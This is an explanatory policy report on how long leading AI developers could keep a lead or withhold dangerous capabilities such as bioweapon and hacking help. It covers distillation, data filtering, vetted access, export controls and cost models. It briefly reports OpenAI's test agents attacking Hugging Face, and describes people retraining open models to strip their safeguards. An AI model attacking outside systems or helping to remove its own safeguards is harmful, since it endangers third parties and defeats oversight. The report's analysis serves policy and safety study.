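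Limits on computing power would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses proportionally less ground. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each halving of computing power sets a company back about three and a quarter months. American companies that halved their research computing power would therefore lose about three months of a lead that ChinaTalk puts at nine months, and those that gave up three-quarters of it would lose about six and a half. This estimate is based on past progress, however, and computing power could matter more as AI does more of the research.

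It is harder to estimate how much of a lead a limit on automated research would use up. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, progress without AI would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2 times its earlier pace. A rival that continued at 1.9 times that pace would erase a seven-month lead in about a year and a half, and one that depends on drafting would need longer. Gan's results for older models suggest that such a limit can raise the total risk even if the lead survives.

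Release delays would probably preserve the true lead, and according to ChinaTalk they might even widen it. If drafting is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies, American companies that hold each model back for six more months deprive them of about six months of newer models to learn from. Gan's equation gives an extreme case, in which a follower six months behind can learn only from models the leader finished at least six months ago. None of those is better than its own, so diffusion stops and the follower's speed falls from 0.0076 a month to 0.0014. In reality, some diffusion would continue through gossip, job changes and theft. But outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, so delaying its release protects it better than hiding its reasoning.

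A delay of this kind would make the lead look shorter when measured by release dates, even if it had grown. It would also keep a new model from customers who could use it to defend themselves. ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own testing, so a later release date would not have stopped them. ChinaTalk suggests that governments could combine delays with limits on inputs. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to their Chinese competitors.

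### If the follower borrows less than it seems

All of these estimates assume that Chinese companies borrow much of their progress. If they borrow less, a pause becomes riskier. Gan recalculates the example for a follower that is still six months behind but does more of its own research. Catching up with a halted leader takes 9.1 months if diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, 7.6 months if it supplies 41 percent, and 6 months if it supplies none. A leader that planned a 12-month pause assuming a share of 81 percent would lose its lead well before the pause ended if the true share were 41 percent.

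Recent news gives the assumption some support. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Zhipu who attributes the delay of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly to better American safeguards against distillation. The safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, according to the report. But the sources are anonymous, and Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size thanks to a new design. If that is true, the pressure is also leading Chinese companies to innovate.

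Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards and the new chip restrictions to affect different stages of model development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he says that limits on distillation work faster, because companies use other models' answers in the later training that produces updates between major releases. Flagship models begin with a much larger training run, which depends on computing power. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing that access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

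### Whether a pause helps the follower become independent

The same pressure gives China a stronger reason to stop depending on American technology. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), and Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs almost as well as Western chips.

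China is still far from making enough of its own AI chips. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips at the end of 2027. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of chip that its South Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. American companies would therefore probably lose less of their lead by slowing down in 2027 than by slowing down after China has an adequate supply of its own chips.

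Others worry that China would use a pause to exploit strengths unrelated to copying, but Qian thinks this fear is mostly misplaced. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the extra power into much useful computing without more advanced chips and memory. The famous researchers who return to China are also exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian expects anxiety about China to persist despite such evidence, so that "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down, however large the lead.

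A follower that overtakes a paused leader may not stay ahead. Gan considers a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower races. The follower passes it after a year, but then has nobody to copy and advances much more slowly through its own research. When the leader restarts, it has three more years of computing power and still finishes first, at month 39.6. This is reassuring only if the follower can do nothing decisive during its two years ahead.

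A cautious leader could keep part of its lead in reserve. In Gan's scenario, the follower catches up by the end of a 12-month pause. If the leader instead uses 5 percent of its computing power for research and 25 percent for safety throughout, the follower is always at least 4.5 months from catching up, but the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent, compared with 29 percent under the pause.

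## Which dangerous capabilities can be withheld

Much of what a leading country's AI companies build reaches others within months, whether the country races or slows down. Its government could accept this and still try to keep a few especially dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

### A narrower aim than a general lead

A country that wants a general lead has to stay ahead of a rival's best engineers in everything that matters. Nonproliferation tries to withhold one dangerous ability at a time, such as making a virus, mainly from terrorists and criminals, who have far less money and talent than a state.

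Rival states may even want each other to keep dangerous materials secure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material, because neither country gains if some of it goes missing. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped contain Russia's unsecured uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might likewise start tracking its AI chips if the United States did.

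Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop terrorists and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction, but they do not propose to keep advanced AI from China. Protecting a company's models against the world's most capable spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about theft by a superpower than about the public release of a model that can help to build weapons of mass destruction, because a release makes it available to everyone.

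A narrow aim also requires a defined target, which American policy has mostly lacked. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that Washington justified its controls by citing weapons and hacking, but wrote the rules around chips and computing power. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended those rules, and within four months announced it would withdraw the extension because of the burden on industry. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think the policy changed so easily because nobody had specified which harm it was meant to prevent. They would judge a system by what it can do, so a small program that designs nerve agents would count as a weapon, but a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to spot military targets would not.

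### Why a dangerous skill might leak anyway

General capabilities spread through distillation, open-weight releases, published research and theft, and there is no obvious reason why dangerous ones can't spread the same way. The AI Security Institute estimates that hacking skill already reaches open-weight models within four to seven months.

The gap in biology was even smaller on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2025 evaluation of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

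Anyone who argues for withholding a particular skill therefore has to explain why it would be an exception. Perhaps too few people want it, developers can leave it out of their models, or companies can reserve it for vetted users. The skill may also be useless without something scarce.

### Whether too few people want it

Companies copy the skills their customers pay for. Coding sells well, but no AI company has paying customers for help with bioweapons, so none has a commercial reason to send a rival's model millions of questions about bioweapons. Weak demand could therefore slow distillation of the most specialised weapons knowledge.

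Safeguards do little to withhold dangerous capabilities in open-weight models, because one person can remove them and share the altered model with everyone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to switch off their safeguards. Altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

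A developer can also spread a dangerous skill without meaning to. A model that helps biologists fix failed experiments will help some people fix harmful ones.

### Whether developers can leave it out

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and anyone with the weights can make it usable again by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Researchers have also tried to remove the knowledge itself, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that a skill is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, and that developers should control the training data instead.

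O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They built a two-stage filter. A keyword list flagged any document containing at least two suspect terms, and a small AI model then judged whether the flagged documents were dangerous. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

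The filtered models had little knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a technique that scrambles the model's processing of a forbidden topic largely prevented this. No defence stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents containing the dangerous information.

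O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 training steps is not much, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more for little money. They expect the training text to be harder to get. The public set of biology documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and it is a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. An amateur would struggle to produce a comparable set, but a state would not.

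These were small models, tested with multiple-choice questions, and other work is mixed on whether filtering would still succeed in bigger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more as the models grew. But Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a filter was ineffective on gpt-oss. They think filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science, and they call it an open question whether it can work for hacking, where the dangerous skill is closely tied to the useful one. A programmer needs the same knowledge to find a flaw whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

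Also, filtering protects the public only if every developer of a sufficiently strong open model does it, because one equally strong unfiltered model gives everyone the skill that the other developers left out.

### Whether companies can reserve it for vetted users

A company that keeps its weights private can decide who gets which abilities. Developers can confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training and cut that part out of the public version, so one training run produces both a public model and a full one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everybody the same filtered model but letting only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive documents.

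Access can be restricted skill by skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents carry out biology tasks, recommends blocking all users from getting help with evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It recommends tiered access to two other skills, designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots.

A company can also correct mistakes in a private model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reports that an early version rarely refused to help evade DNA screening when tested without the separate programs that screen questions and answers. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every time. The versions with all the safeguards meant for the public refused throughout the testing. A company cannot make such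 repairs to an open model after release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 but could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

Vetting makes things harder for honest users who are not on the list. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models about a method for clearing human cells out of patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models answered, so the refusal inconvenienced a scientist without keeping the information from anyone. Quick gave the highest score, 85 percent, to reports from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The test used one harmless question and one judge, so it doesn't show whether open models would help with a weapon.

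Defenders can also lack access to capable models. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, a technology executive says Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July because it had no access to frontier models that were capable enough.

### Whether the harm needs something scarce

The last possible barrier is outside the model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI may make information easier to get, but a biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Governments can act on each of these, for example by screening orders of synthetic DNA or tracking dangerous materials. New American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security News Wire listed in November 2026, drew tempered praise from biosecurity experts.

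Such controls work whichever model an attacker uses, so they are the only one of these barriers that remains effective after someone publishes an unfiltered open model. No such controls exist for hacking. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a vulnerable target, and a model that writes good code supplies most of what else the attack requires. The table compares the two skills on all four counts.

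| | Help with biological weapons | Help with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the skill | Very few people want the weapon, but many biologists want much of the same knowledge | Software companies and security teams everywhere |
| Leaving it out of the model | Promising in small models, if the filter covers a whole field | Unproven, because the skill overlaps with ordinary coding |
| Reserving it for vetted users | Feasible for closed models, since most legitimate users work at known institutions | Harder, since every school, hospital and small firm needs defending |
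| Scarce inputs | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Almost none |

### What AI adds for a novice in the laboratory

How much these barriers matter in biology depends on how much an untrained person can do with AI's help. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training and the goal of each task, but no other instructions.

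Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

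The trial cannot rule out an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a terrorist could do alone, and it leaves out the obstacles that physical controls rely on.

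The effect is much larger in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The biggest gain was in designing DNA fragments, one of the skills for which *ABC-Bench* proposes tiered access. Part of the difference from the laboratory results is probably due to the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

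Some of the difference may have come from bad advice, though. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong answers, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. The 2026 models were more accurate. If wrong advice held people back, the trial's result will not stay reassuring for long. No one has published a comparable trial with newer models.

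Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports their argument, because more than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

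### What AI adds for a hacker

Hackers don't need a laboratory to turn knowledge into damage. Kapoor and Narayanan do not find this alarming in itself. Programs that hunt for software flaws have been better than people at it for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders use them too, and have the advantage of knowing their own systems. But the transition was painful, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again. They accept that restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run, but not for longer while open models are only months behind.

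A wave of critical flaws disclosed in autumn 2026 tested that view. Some were in GitLab, a widely used platform for developing software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, says people called the episode "Black October". He took it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were patching. The disclosures show how little time anyone would have to withhold such a skill once models can find flaws in bulk, but not how many flaws criminals used or whether open or closed models found them.

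### Chips, weights and models

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the fullest plan for withholding dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues model the plan on controls over weapons of mass destruction, and it covers each stage at which a capability could leak.

- For chips, sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stay where the records put them. Chips could also measure signal delays to estimate their own location, and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.
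- For model weights and research secrets, companies would limit access to staff who need it, and governments would help to vet those staff. Countries would agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.
- For the models that people use, developers would combine refusals, filters on questions and answers, and identity checks that give scientists fuller access. Governments would test these safeguards. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their AI to cause great harm.

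None of these measures has to be perfect, because each is supposed to catch some of what the others miss. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is meant to give governments time to make society more resilient, and that it is not a permanent solution.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that nonproliferation has a single point of failure also applies to this plan. If nonproliferation is the main defence, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could break it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. The plan has many layers, but they all protect the path from chips to a finished model, and a single open-weight release bypasses them all. A terrorist who downloads a model needs far fewer chips to run it than it took to train, doesn't have to get past company security, and can switch off the filters. Most of the plan therefore depends on the agreement not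 to release such models.

Chip controls would also miss small models that can run on weak hardware. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's restricted chips. Small models can be powerful in biology as well. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect and kill bacteria, and such models can be relatively lightweight.

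Governments would find it hard to decide which models count as expert virologists under the release ban. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperform experts on some written biology tests. If the agreement used such tests, models already available for download might qualify. If it instead measured how well novices do lab work with a model's help, the only large trial so far would not show that any model qualifies.

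### What made earlier technologies controllable

Most of these proposals are modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. Those weapons have spread slowly because the uranium or plutonium for a bomb is hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it before and after every shipment. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that enforcement has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

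Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, compares how states have dealt with several new technologies. An organisation enforces the treaty on chemical weapons, but the treaty on biological weapons has only limited means of enforcement. United Nations expert groups have produced non-binding recommendations on hacking, and no agreement restricts automation, although armies have long used it in precision-guided weapons and missile defence. Dumbacher concludes that states have controlled weapons whose tests, numbers or use others can see, and have failed to control information technology. She expects advanced AI to follow the same pattern as information technology.

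Even the successful regimes control materials much better than knowledge. The American government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, using export controls and a criminal investigation of one programmer, but gave up after court rulings. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress passed a narrower law that applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

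By this record, governments have a fair chance of controlling the physical steps towards a biological weapon, but a poor chance of controlling software that explains how to carry them out. Hacking requires only software, so it would be hard to control too. Violations of a ban on releasing certain open models would be easier to detect than violations of most arms control agreements, because a developer cannot publish a model in secret the way a country can hide a laboratory. Other governments would know at once if someone broke the rule, but by then anyone could have a copy of the model.

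## How long withholding lasts as costs fall

Even if a government never changes its control on a dangerous AI capability, the control can keep out fewer people each year. It makes the capability more expensive to get, but the underlying cost keeps falling as chips improve, researchers find more efficient ways to train models, and knowledge spreads. Eventually the capability costs less with the control in place than it once cost without it.

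### Why a control weakens without anyone relaxing it

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models this process for RAND. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire, so a control deters only those who value the capability at more than its old cost but less than its new one. Suppose a control raises the cost from $10 million to $100 million. A criminal group that values the capability at $50 million gives up, while a state that values it at $1 billion still pays. A hobbyist with $1,000 could not have afforded it even before the control.

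As the cost of a capability falls, more actors find it worth having. The authorities tolerate access by some of them, perhaps vetted laboratories, and have to stop the rest, so their burden grows with the number of actors they are not prepared to accept.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly withholding can fail. Suppose ten groups want a capability now, falling costs triple that number every year, and the authorities will tolerate 20 groups having it and can stop 200 more. After two years, 90 groups want it and the authorities have to stop 70. After three years, 270 want it and the authorities would have to stop 250, which is more than they can. Doubling their capacity to 400 would postpone the failure by only seven months.

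Sytsma writes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. By the logic of the model, the three should be these:

- The cost of acquiring the capability keeps falling.
- Private demand outgrows the access that the regime tolerates.
- The burden of enforcement outgrows what the regime can sustain.

Falling costs are presumably the condition that policy cannot influence, because chips and algorithms improve whatever one government does. Export controls and rules on renting computing power can hold back demand by raising the price. Governments can also choose kinds of enforcement that cost only slightly more as the number of actors rises. For example, inspecting the few factories that make advanced AI chips costs about the same whether ten groups want a capability or ten thousand, while the cost of investigating each group rises with the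 number of groups.

Sytsma expects such tools to contain capabilities for a limited time, and perhaps never permanently. In the long run, controlling the scarce inputs needed to turn a capability into harm is more promising. For biological weapons, RAND (2026) proposes wider screening of the materials and the customers who order them.

### How much time a control buys

A simple formula gives the size of the window. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of c each year and a control multiplies the cost by m, the control has lost its effect once the cost has fallen by a factor of m. That takes t years, where c^t = m, so:

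t = ln(m) / ln(c)

If a control makes a capability ten times as expensive, ln(m) is 2.30. If costs fall threefold a year, ln(c) is 1.10 and the control delays the capability by about 25 months. If they fall sixfold a year, ln(c) is 1.79 and the delay is about 15 months.

If a capability costs $100 million when it first appears and its cost falls threefold a year, a group that can spend $1 million can afford it after about 50 months without the control and 75 months with it. A group with $10 million waits about 25 months without the control and 50 with it. The control delays both groups by about 25 months, provided their budgets stay fixed.

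The table gives the months bought by controls of different strengths.

| Yearly fall in cost | Control doubles the cost | Control multiplies it by 10 | Control multiplies it by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 3-fold | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 6-fold | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 60-fold | 2 | 7 | 13 |

Stricter controls have diminishing returns, because doubling how long a control lasts requires squaring the factor by which it raises costs, from 10 to 100. A tenfold control would also last twice as long if costs fell 3.2-fold a year instead of 10-fold.

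### How fast costs fall

Estimates of c usually measure the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of the best known, from Epoch AI, Amodei and a paper called *Price of Progress*, and all are three- or fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a range of two- to sixfold.

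Higher estimates come from looking only at the model that has reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis index. The compute needed fell at a different rate for each capability level, and a weighted average of these rates was about 60-fold a year. The analyst chose the weights by judgement.

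All of these figures are rough. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Most estimates also miss much of the later training that now produces a large share of the gains. With so few models to compare, a line fitted to the data can imply absurd rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one careless reading would give a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times. Over Ho's range, a tenfold control would last between 7 and 40 months.

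Costs may also fall more slowly for a small group cut off from the leading companies than for the industry as a whole. Ho thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data, including data written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with 3 percent of the computing power. Distilling a leading model can therefore immediately cancel out a control that raises costs tenfold, while groups that can't do this have to wait for slower improvements. Measures against distillation raise the cost of a capability and also slow the rate at which that cost falls.

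The rest of the gain may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from larger training runs rather than new inventions. Ho describes one of its comparisons, in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. Someone who can afford only small runs therefore gets less from the same invention. But these experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so the paper's conclusions about large runs rest on extrapolation.

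Falling computing prices shorten the window further, because the estimates count only the amount of computing needed. If chips delivered 40 percent more computing per dollar each year, a threefold annual fall in the computing needed would become a 4.2-fold fall in cost, and a tenfold control would last 19 months instead of 25.

Budgets also grow, at least for companies and states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a company's computing power grows that fast while the amount it needs for a fixed target falls threefold a year, the ratio between them improves 15-fold a year. A tenfold control then delays the company by only about ten months. A sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power sets it back about a year, close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress expects for China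 without distillation. The same control can therefore delay a terrorist group for two years but a well-funded rival for less than one.

### What happens when someone publishes the model

The formula applies to people who have to train a model themselves, and most people never have to. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips to train but only a few to run. If training costs fell threefold a year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would still take more than eight years to become feasible for someone with eight. Toner observes that a capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Much of the difference arises because other people train the models and give them away.

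How long a control delays access therefore depends on the fastest capable developer that publishes its weights and is outside the control's reach. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, so a control that delays terrorists' own training by 25 months adds no delay in that field unless it also slows open-weight developers. Chip export controls do slow some of those developers. Limiting who may use an American company's models slows them only to the extent that it stops distillation.

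Lawfare describes what happened when the United States first put export controls on an AI model instead of chips, in June 2026. The affected company could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, and a Japanese laboratory promoted a new model as free of export-control risk. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the rule, but the rule gave Zhipu a selling point.

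Controls can also make proliferation worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users move between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot when policy changes their relative cost. A policy may move users to monitored channels as intended, have little effect, or push them to unmonitored ones. A company that runs a closed model can ban a user or report suspicious requests. If a rule makes that model expensive or inconvenient for legitimate customers, some will switch to an open model that nobody monitors, and their business will help fund the next open model.

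Governments may respond to controls by building substitutes. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives the example of satellite navigation, where the world depended on an American system. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building their own systems, even though Europe was an American ally. If restrictions on AI models have the same effect, they will delay some users now but create more developers who can release models later.

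### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between frontier models and models that have proliferated. Because costs are falling, she argues, this gap gives people a limited time to prepare for what they know malicious actors will soon be able to do with AI.

Toner argues against making nonproliferation permanent with a thought experiment about uranium. Suppose advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount and enrichment of uranium needed for a bomb. At first, governments could watch the few places with large stocks and advanced enrichment plants, but later they would have to watch many more. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would grow more invasive and less effective each year. Nuclear technology did not develop like this, but Toner thinks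 AI is doing so.

Sytsma's model gives a similar result. As costs fall, the authorities have to police more actors, and those actors need less equipment that anyone could notice. Toner's objection is therefore partly about freedom. A government determined to keep a cheap capability from everyone would eventually have to inspect ordinary people's computers.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited nonproliferation can delay wide availability, and she values the present practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting can start the buffer earlier, because people can begin preparing as soon as they see a capability coming. In spring 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI help with making known pathogens, after OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. If she was right,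 defenders in biology have had much more time to prepare than the lag between closed and open models alone would give them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft and give defenders time, which is close to her own position. Hendrycks and colleagues also call their plan temporary, although Toner takes their paper to argue for indefinitely preventing such models from spreading. Governments that accept either view would act similarly at first. Once a capability became cheap, one government would keep tightening its controls while the other would stop trying to contain the capability.

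A buffer may be too short to use. RAND's biosecurity researchers warn that some of the safeguards they recommend will take years to build, test and put in place. The four to seven months in hacking is very little by comparison, and even the 25 months from a tenfold control may not be enough. Toner also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. Governments can start early on dangers that forecasters recognise, but for the rest they have at most the time that the controls provide.

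### Whether rivals could slow the fall in costs

The strongest reply to Toner is that governments could restrict the research and training that make dangerous capabilities cheap. In the uranium example, the cost falls on its own, but in AI it falls because of the work of companies and researchers, most of them in a few countries. If those countries agreed to limit that work, c would fall and every other control would last longer.

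Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how states could do this. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips to ensure they went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that makes AI generally more capable, because otherwise a model trained below the limit would soon be as dangerous as one above it. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

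Such an agreement might not have to stop all AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a rule that limits computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. A model that could do AI research would speed up the fall in costs, so limiting that ability protects the other controls. The paper treats keeping existing models, algorithms and data from spreading as a second line of defence.

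Rivals have some reason to want this. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country can manage the misuse of very advanced AI alone, such as groups using it to develop new weapons or AI agents setting off a crisis. Monitoring is also easier for now because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and so few researchers can advance frontier AI that a government would struggle to recruit them secretly.

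Toner's argument does not rule out an agreement on training. It applies to capabilities that already exist and are getting cheaper, whereas such an agreement would stop a dangerous capability from being built at all. Building a new frontier capability takes enormous clusters that governments can find. Toner thinks chip controls are more realistic against clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips than against eight chips in a basement, and she sees promise in using features built into chips to verify agreements between the United States and China.

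An agreement therefore has to come before a dangerous model is trained, and for some capabilities it is already too late. Zhipu has published models that can build cyberattacks from end to end, and no agreement on future training can recall them. Barnett doubts that states could verify that even an unpublished model had been deleted, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and anyone who holds them can copy them. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, which is close to what Toner warns about.

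The plan has other weak points. States may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, and smugglers have no reason to record their chips. Developers could learn to train one model across many small, permitted clusters. Governments might enforce limits on research by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but researchers could move to countries that did not take part.

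Every year of progress before an agreement also makes the agreement harder to enforce, because the limit on training has to come down and inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects that controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would reach that point in about ten years if the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, or in five years if it fell tenfold.

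## Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

While governments are withholding a dangerous AI capability, they can prepare society so that the capability does less harm when it spreads. They can also keep reducing the harm afterwards, when anyone can download the capability and controls no longer work.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

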